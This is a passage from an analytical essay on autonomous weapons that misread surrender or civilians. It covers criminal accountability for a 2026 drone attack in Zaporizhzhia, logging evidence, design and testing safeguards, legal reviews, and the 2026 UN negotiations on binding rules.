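The risk of unfair blame is greatest in the second of the four versions of the surrender case. An inquiry would find a named supervisor who could have vetoed the attack, and it could easily conclude that the cause was human error. It might overlook the officer who gave her five drones, the designer who hid the video and the official who accepted the weapon's error rate.

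Coco's suggested negligence offence could make this worse if prosecutors used it mainly against supervisors. He cites early research in which people who were accountable for their decisions showed less automation bias, though the finding is disputed. But accountability can encourage a supervisor to check the video only if she has video and time to watch it. A fair law would therefore also have to cover the people who decide what she can see and how many drones she must watch.

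### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that current law depends too heavily on individual intent. His example is the Russian drone attack that killed three people near a petrol station in July 2026. He asks who intended those deaths when, in his view, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

He is probably right that a prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone intended to kill these three people. But the Rome Statute also makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects, even if nobody dies. According to the Ukrainian account, people chose the petrol station as the target. If they knew it had no military use, they intended to attack a civilian object, regardless of which propane tank the software selected. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert quoted by Kramer, calls the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality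 to track specific objects". By that description, the people who programmed it closely resemble people who enter a missile's target coordinates.

The ICC has already taken this approach to missile strikes. In March 2024 it issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. The charges included directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive incidental harm to civilians. Neither charge requires proof that the commanders wanted particular people to die.

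Castellanos-Jankiewicz has a stronger argument about drones that search for targets after jamming cuts their links. Only decisions made before launch can then count towards anyone's liability, and the operator may never have seen what the drone attacks. He thinks a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if such a weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. He also objects that the UN expert group's latest report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems.

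The Zaporizhzhia attack had no supervisor to blame, but the crew that launched the drone could still be blamed for more than it controlled. If Russia was testing autonomous drones on the city's petrol stations, as local officials say, the officers who chose those targets are probably more responsible than the soldiers who launched one drone.

Ukrainian investigators have examined the wreckage, but no suspect or charge over the three deaths had been reported by early December 2026. No one appears to have stood trial anywhere for a death caused by an autonomous weapon misreading a human signal. Ukraine does investigate drone attacks on civilians as possible war crimes. After drones killed two women in Zaporizhzhia on 22 June, prosecutors opened a case under Article 438 of the criminal code, according to Ukrinform's *Drone attack on Zaporizhzhia kills two, wounds seven* (2026). A headline carried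 by ZMINA's *Russian strike on petrol station in Ukraine’s Dnipropetrovsk Oblast kills three* (2026) gives the number of Russian drone strikes on civilians under investigation as over 16,000.

Cases about piloted drones have gone further. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region had killed roughly 150 people and were war crimes and crimes against humanity, according to JURIST's *UN investigators* (2025). Ukrainian prosecutors have since identified ten Russian servicemen as suspects in drone attacks on Kherson residents and notified them in their absence, as UNN's *Prosecutor General* reports.

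UNN's *Walked under a white flag* (2025) reports that Russian FPV drones killed two unarmed civilians who were walking with a white flag near the village of Kruhliakivka on 3 November 2025. The attack is under investigation. FPV drones normally send live video to a pilot, so if investigators can identify the pilots and recover the video, they may be able to show that the pilots saw the flag. In Zaporizhzhia, according to the Ukrainian account, nobody was watching through the camera, so a prosecutor could not use video to prove what a pilot knew.

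### Records as evidence

To find out why a weapon killed a surrendering man, investigators need to know what its camera recorded, what its software registered and what its supervisor saw, because these may differ.

| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Were his raised hands visible to the weapon? | The unprocessed video |
| Did the software register them? | The scores for every category in each frame, including those below the threshold |
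| What would the weapon attack? | The target profile, thresholds, software version and task limits |
| What did the supervisor see, and when? | A recording of her screen and of every button she pressed |
| What happened to her stop order? | The time of each message sent, received or rejected, with the reason for any rejection |

The console's and the drone's clocks also have to be synchronized. If the console's clock is two seconds ahead, a stop order sent just before the veto window closed could appear to have been sent after it closed.

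The unprocessed video is the most important record because a log of the software's output contains only what the software registered. Devitt suggests that an autonomous vehicle's logbook could compress uneventful periods and draw attention to changes or ambiguity. This would be useful on a long sea voyage, but it could ruin an investigation into a missed surrender. If the software did not register the man's raised hands, it might treat those seconds as uneventful and leave them out.

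Twenty minutes of video at five megabits a second takes up about 750 megabytes, which fits easily on a small memory card. Preserving the video is harder because an attack drone usually destroys itself. The drone could transmit its records before impact, but not through jamming. A protected memory unit might survive, as flight recorders do, but it would add weight and leave less room for explosives or batteries. The supervisor's console can keep its own copy of what it receives, but that copy ends when the link fails.

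Even if the records survive, the army that carried out the attack will often control them. It may refuse to release them for security reasons, and the manufacturer may say that they would reveal trade secrets. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the 1949 Corfu Channel case, after mines damaged British warships in Albanian waters. It held that when one state has exclusive control of the place where the evidence is, the other may rely more freely on inference. A court could reason similarly about a weapon's logs, but only in a claim against a state. A criminal court would still need proof beyond reasonable doubt against a particular person.

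In Zaporizhzhia, the attacked side recovered the drone's computer, but the published accounts do not mention any record of what its camera registered in the last seconds. According to Kramer, some of the other autonomous drones tested on the city did not explode, so investigators may learn more from those. They could read the computer from the July attack only because it was unencrypted. Armies have reason to encrypt such computers, because an enemy who can read the list of targets can hide those targets or build decoys.

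## Which designs and rules would reduce these errors?

Engineers and commanders can prevent some misreadings by restricting when a weapon attacks, where it searches and what it treats as a target. A complete record of a misread surrender may help a court later, but it can't protect the person who surrendered. Each restriction also prevents some lawful attacks, so an army that adopts one alone may fear losing an advantage to an enemy that doesn't. This is one reason many governments want common rules.

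### Holding fire by default

A weapon that needs an operator's consent holds fire if the operator is asleep, busy or cut off. In the earlier example of 1,000 announced attacks, requiring consent prevented ten wrong attacks and 190 lawful ones. Requiring consent helps much less when the operator is watching but mistaken, like the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado, or when a man surrenders after the operator has approved the attack.

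An army could save operators' time by having the weapon refer an attack to them only when its software gives a low confidence score. Sparrow objects that the software may wrongly classify a soldier as not surrendering, in which case the weapon would attack without review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed attacks are wrong, and the software gives low scores to 150 attacks, including 20 of the wrong ones. An operator who reviews only those 150 has far fewer to check but cannot stop the other 30 wrong attacks. If the weapon also sent her 100 of the remaining 850 attacks, chosen at random, she would see three or four of those 30 on average. This would save few people directly, but it would alert the army that its software was making mistakes even when its confidence scores were high.

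Designers can also make a drone break off its attack when its radio link fails. This could protect a man who surrenders after jamming has left the supervisor unable to veto the attack. But an enemy could then stop an attack by jamming the link, which is why armies want drones that can finish an attack without one. A narrower default would reduce this problem. The weapon could carry on against an incoming missile but break off against anything that may have people in or near it.

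Breaking off an attack takes time too. A drone that can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, shifts its point of impact by ½ × 20 × t² metres in t seconds. It needs one second to miss by 10 metres and about 1.7 seconds to miss by 30. If the drone is sent a signal every second and treats the link as lost after three are missing, a failure in the last four seconds or so before impact leaves too little time to turn away. An operator can choose an empty field before launch where the drone can come down, but a city may not have one.

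The software could use two thresholds. The drone might attack a person who scores above 0.9, leave the person alone below 0.5, and keep circling in between. This would come closer to Article 50(1), the rule on doubtful cases, as long as the drone also left if the score stayed in between. A soldier with a slung rifle would have time to put it down. But circling uses up battery, and the middle band doesn't protect people whom the software wrongly scores above 0.9 or fails to detect.

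### Smaller areas and shorter searches

An operator's check of an area becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches. If civilians arrive at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that at least one has arrived after T hours is 1 − e^(−T/2). That is 8 per cent after ten minutes, 22 per cent after half an hour and 63 per cent after two hours. If cutting the area to a quarter also cut arrivals to a quarter, the two-hour figure would fall to 22 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because people arrive in groups and at particular times, such as market day.

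The chance of meeting someone who has surrendered also rises with time, though Sparrow expects it to rise less than proportionally, because troops take prisoners away. A long search is arguably acceptable if the overall risk of hitting a surrendered soldier is low enough. Sparrow's possible reply is that if attackers owe precautions to the particular person they may kill, a low average risk calculated before launch doesn't meet that duty, since nobody has checked whether this person has surrendered. A short search largely avoids the dispute, because the operator can look at most of the potential targets shortly before the attack.

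Short searches need more launches and miss targets that arrive later. They also don't protect a farmer whom the operator misjudged at the start. Even so, limiting how long a weapon searches has had diplomatic support for some time. The UN expert group's 2023 report listed limits on target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

### Attacking objects instead of people

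Under Additional Protocol I, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a bus becomes one by use while it carries troops. If autonomous weapons were allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, a drone would not need to determine who was on a bus.

The restriction would still leave armoured ambulances at risk. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) includes a photograph of two British armoured vehicles of the same model, one used by engineers and the other by medics. Only small painted emblems distinguish them. The restriction also wouldn't protect a surrendering tank crew or a child standing beside the tank.

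John Canning, an early participant in the American debate, suggested machines that would target soldiers' weapons instead of the soldiers, for example by cutting up rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow doubts that this would work and points out that a strike powerful enough to disable a gun can kill its crew. He adds that "non-lethal" weapons such as rubber bullets sometimes kill, so soldiers who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked with those either.

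Canning also suggested that autonomous weapons attack only unmanned machines. In 2015 Sparrow replied that armies would have little incentive to develop autonomous weapons that could attack only each other. That objection is weaker now, because drones do so much of the fighting in Ukraine that a weapon restricted to shooting them down would be very useful. A small drone has no crew who might surrender, although its wreckage could still hurt people below. The restriction is harder to apply to tanks, since a robotic tank may look just like one with a crew.

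Sparrow thinks the most promising measure is to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare in which surrender is rare or easy to recognise. His example is CAPTOR, an American mine that launched a torpedo at submerged submarines. A submarine crew could surrender by surfacing, where the mine would not attack, so its designers did not have to make it recognise a white flag. There is no equally simple rule for trenches and towns, where most of the people at risk are.

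### Surrender beacons

A surrender beacon would let a weapon detect an internationally agreed radio signal instead of interpreting a posture. Sparrow thinks that aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles could plausibly carry beacons, which would also help their crews surrender to people. He finds it harder to imagine every infantry soldier carrying one, and considers it "wildly implausible" that militias and insurgents would equip their members with them. Electronics have become cheaper since 2015, which weakens the objection about infantry. But some commanders, including some in regular armies, may not want their soldiers to be able to surrender at the press of a button.

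Sparrow worries mainly about people without a working beacon. If states made the beacon the only way to surrender to an autonomous weapon, a soldier who had lost his could not surrender, even by raising his hands. If the traditional signals still counted, the weapon would have to recognise them too, and the beacon would not have solved the problem. Sparrow leaves open whether a beacon-only rule could be acceptable. It resembles an order to give no quarter, but no arrangement can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds.

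Using surrender beacons alongside the traditional signals could save many people. Suppose a weapon's camera software recognises 70 per cent of surrenders, and the weapon receives a beacon signal in 60 per cent of them. If the two are independent, the weapon misses 12 per cent of surrenders (0.3 × 0.4) instead of 30 per cent. But if the manufacturer then dropped the camera software because the beacon seemed simpler, the weapon would miss 40 per cent. A treaty on beacons would therefore need to state that a missing signal does not prove that a soldier is still fighting.

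Beacons would also fail in some of the situations where people most need them. Jamming is a major reason for using autonomous weapons, and it could also drown out the beacon's signal. An unconscious soldier can't switch a beacon on. If a signal comes from a trench with six men in it, the weapon can't tell which of them is surrendering, and a soldier could feign surrender by pressing the button.

### Emblems that machines can read

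The red cross and red crescent were designed for human eyes. Each pixel in a thermal image taken from search height covers nine centimetres, by the earlier estimate, so a ten-centimetre emblem on a medic's armband would be about one pixel wide. A two-metre emblem on a roof would be about 22 pixels wide, but the paint might not show up on a thermal camera at all.

The law already allows for other markings. An annex to Additional Protocol I recommends painting the red part of the emblem over a black primer, which helps infrared instruments detect it, and provides for flashing blue lights, radio signals and electronic identification. Hinck and colleagues, most of them from the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, propose a cross-frequency emblem that combines passive and active markings and uses machine learning to recognise them. The table gives examples of markings that different sensors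 could detect.

| Sensor | Possible marking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Painted emblem or flashing light | Distance, darkness and mud hide it |
| Thermal camera | Panel that gives off more or less heat than its surroundings | Dirt and weather reduce the contrast |
| Radar | Metal reflector that returns the beam to its source | Its strength depends on the wavelength |
| Radio receiver | Coded transmission | It needs power, and jamming can block it |

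The simplest radar marking is a corner reflector, which consists of three triangular metal plates at right angles. Its maximum radar cross-section, or apparent size to a radar, is 4πa⁴/(3λ²), where a is the length of each edge shared by two plates and λ is the radar's wavelength. With ten-centimetre edges, the cross-section is about 41 square metres at a wavelength of 3.2 millimetres, but only about half a square metre at three centimetres. An emblem for all radars would need several reflectors, arranged in a pattern that a weapon could distinguish from scrap metal.

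A marking works only if the weapon's software treats it as a reason to hold fire. Hinck and colleagues describe SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches for targets within about 150 metres. It checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks if two of the three match. An armoured ambulance with a warm engine would probably match all three. Unless engineers gave the shell a rule that overrode these criteria, a reflector would not help and might make the ambulance easier to find. To make markings work, armies would have to modify or replace the weapons they already own.

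The law reserves the emblem mainly for medical and religious personnel and for medical units and transports. Neither a surrendering rifleman nor a farmer may use it. Giving civilians their own marker would be risky, because soldiers and engineers might start to treat anyone without one as a fighter. That would reverse the rule that a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt.

An armed force might put the emblem on vehicles that aren't entitled to it, and would be more tempted to do so if weapons respected it more reliably. Hinck and colleagues consider encryption and authentication as safeguards. A trusted body would have to issue the codes and cancel stolen ones, and a weapon without a communications link might not receive the cancellation. A real ambulance with a damaged transmitter could also fail authentication. The law protects medics because of their work, even if their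 emblem isn't working, so a failed check alone could not justify an attack.

An emblem can also expose the people who carry it. A radio signal reveals the medics' position to everyone in range, including an enemy planning to attack them. Hinck and colleagues note that attackers have hit medical facilities even after staff had shared their coordinates, citing the American airstrikes that killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. A transmitter that transmitted only when a weapon queried it would reveal less, though an enemy could send queries too. Passive markings are safer in this respect, and medics need to be able to cover or switch off any marking that puts them in danger.

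### Testing before use

Testers can look for misreadings by showing a weapon's software pairs of clips that differ in only one respect. The same man might walk across a field with a hoe and then with a rifle, or raise his arms in a coat and then in a rain poncho. If the software's response changes when it shouldn't, or stays the same when it should change, the testers have found an error and probably its cause. They should report results separately for each signal and each group of people.

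Testing a weapon on clips of 300 people surrendering once each, in different places and weather, would be much better than testing it on clips of ten actors surrendering 30 times each. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon misses fewer than one surrender in 100, testers need about 300 independent trials without a miss. Clips of the same actor resemble one another, so they are not independent. A standard correction divides the number of clips by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of clips per actor and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 clips of ten actors are equivalent to only about 44 independent ones, and a perfect score shows, with the same confidence, only that the weapon misses fewer than about 7 per cent of surrenders.

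Testing only the software leaves out the radio link and the human supervisor. An army could fly an unarmed version of the weapon towards actors, jam its radio, and measure how late a stop order can be sent and still work. It could also mix wrong attacks in with routine ones and count how many the supervisor vetoes. These tests would not show how the software responds to a uniform or trick that the enemy has not yet invented, so testing would have to continue after the weapon entered service.

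### Legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not bound by the article but reviews weapons under its own policy. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether an army can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. For an autonomous weapon, the answer depends heavily on test results, and no treaty sets a limit on how often a weapon may fail to recognize a surrender.

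A good review could still prevent many errors by setting conditions on a weapon's use. Lawyers might approve a drone for use against warships at sea and forbid its use over villages. Reviews are less likely to prevent an operator from drawing the wrong boundary or a stop order from getting lost in combat. States carry out the reviews themselves and seldom publish them, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the reviewers considered surrender.

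Software updates are a particular difficulty because retraining a detector to find more tanks could make it worse at detecting children without changing how the drone looks. In September 2026, France and the United States listed reviews of modified weapons as unresolved, and France also listed the technical details of testing, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

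Networks of weapons cause a similar problem, because reviewers might approve each machine separately without testing the combination that later misreads someone. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes networks in which one machine captures the data, another processes it and a third attacks. These roles can change with the circumstances.

### What the UN expert group agreed

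The text that the expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 calls for "control and human judgment" so that armies comply with the law of war. States have a lot of room to interpret that phrase. Italy said after the adoption that people can exercise this control directly or indirectly. Just before the adoption, Turkey said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require "constant direct human control", according to the United Nations transcript of that session. On Turkey's reading, a commander could exercise control by setting an area and a time limit before launch, even if nobody was watching when a soldier raised his hands. The text would then require neither a supervisor nor a veto window long enough to use.

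Another part of the text could achieve more. The group's chair said the text's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. An army would struggle to meet that requirement if it had never tested whether its drone recognised surrender, or if it didn't know what the drone would do without a link.

The adopted text left out some of the more specific limits. An earlier draft, discussed in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), would have let only a human change a weapon's targets and mission parameters. Such a rule would help prevent a drone from extending its search into a neighbouring village. After the adoption, France said the missing elements included limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters.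 Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute.

The text is not binding, but more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, also considered the adopted version good enough to start from (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

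### The case for banning weapons that target people

The ICRC (2026) wants a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to restrict other autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose effects their operators can't predict.

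Part of the ICRC's case is moral. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST said that weapons that target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". In August 2026, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. This objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake, so more accurate software wouldn't resolve it. People who reject the objection can reply that existing weapons, such as artillery shells, can't recognise a person's humanity either.

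In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the ICRC makes the practical argument that users of these weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike. This matters most when the target is a person, who can become protected within seconds by dropping a rifle. The argument depends on how well weapons recognise such changes, and the published tests of recognition from the air support it for now.

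A ban would also spare everyone the task of choosing an acceptable number of missed surrenders. But if an army replaced the banned weapons with soldiers or drone pilots, they would misread some people too, and nobody has measured whether they would misread more people than the weapons would. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a software update could turn a drone that attacks tanks into one that attacks people without changing how it looks.

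The table assumes that armies comply with both of the ICRC's rules.

| Error | Do the two rules prevent it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon takes a farmer's hoe for a rifle | Yes | An operator's consent, given a close view |
| It misses an infantry soldier's surrender | Yes | A beacon, if he has one |
| It attacks a bus that has dropped off its soldiers | Yes | A shorter search |
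| It attacks a tank crew who are climbing out to surrender | No | A beacon, or breaking off in doubtful cases |
| It overlooks a child beside a tank | No | Use only in areas without civilians |
| It takes an armoured ambulance for a troop carrier | No | An emblem that its sensors can detect |
| It attacks a tank because a stop order never arrived | No | Breaking off when the link fails |

If the account of the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut is accurate, the ban on targeting people would have covered that test. The drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently selected propane tanks rather than people, so the ban would not have applied, but the rule on military objects would have, because a petrol station is not military by nature.

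### The November 2026 conference

Member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the expert text. They act by consensus, so any one of the 128 members can block a decision.

JURIST reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. In September it had praised the expert text but asked for more time, specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law.

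Russia says that existing law covers these weapons and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. That may be true of some of them, but it would be a stronger argument against new rules if armies published error rates that could support it.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The wording was weakened during the final night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft was still a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had been replaced by "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

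The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It did not decide whether the instrument will be binding or whether it will prohibit anything. A ban on targeting people therefore remains possible but is not an agreed part of the group's work. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are understandable, because the group must now produce an instrument, but Russia or the United States can veto whatever it writes.

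Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue one outside the convention. South Africa also wants negotiations but warned in September that spreading them over several forums could deepen divisions. India argued for staying because the convention brings major military powers together with many other states. Governments have negotiated outside the convention before, for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could include the ICRC's ban from the start, but it would bind only the states that joined. Russia, whose drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, would be unlikely to join.
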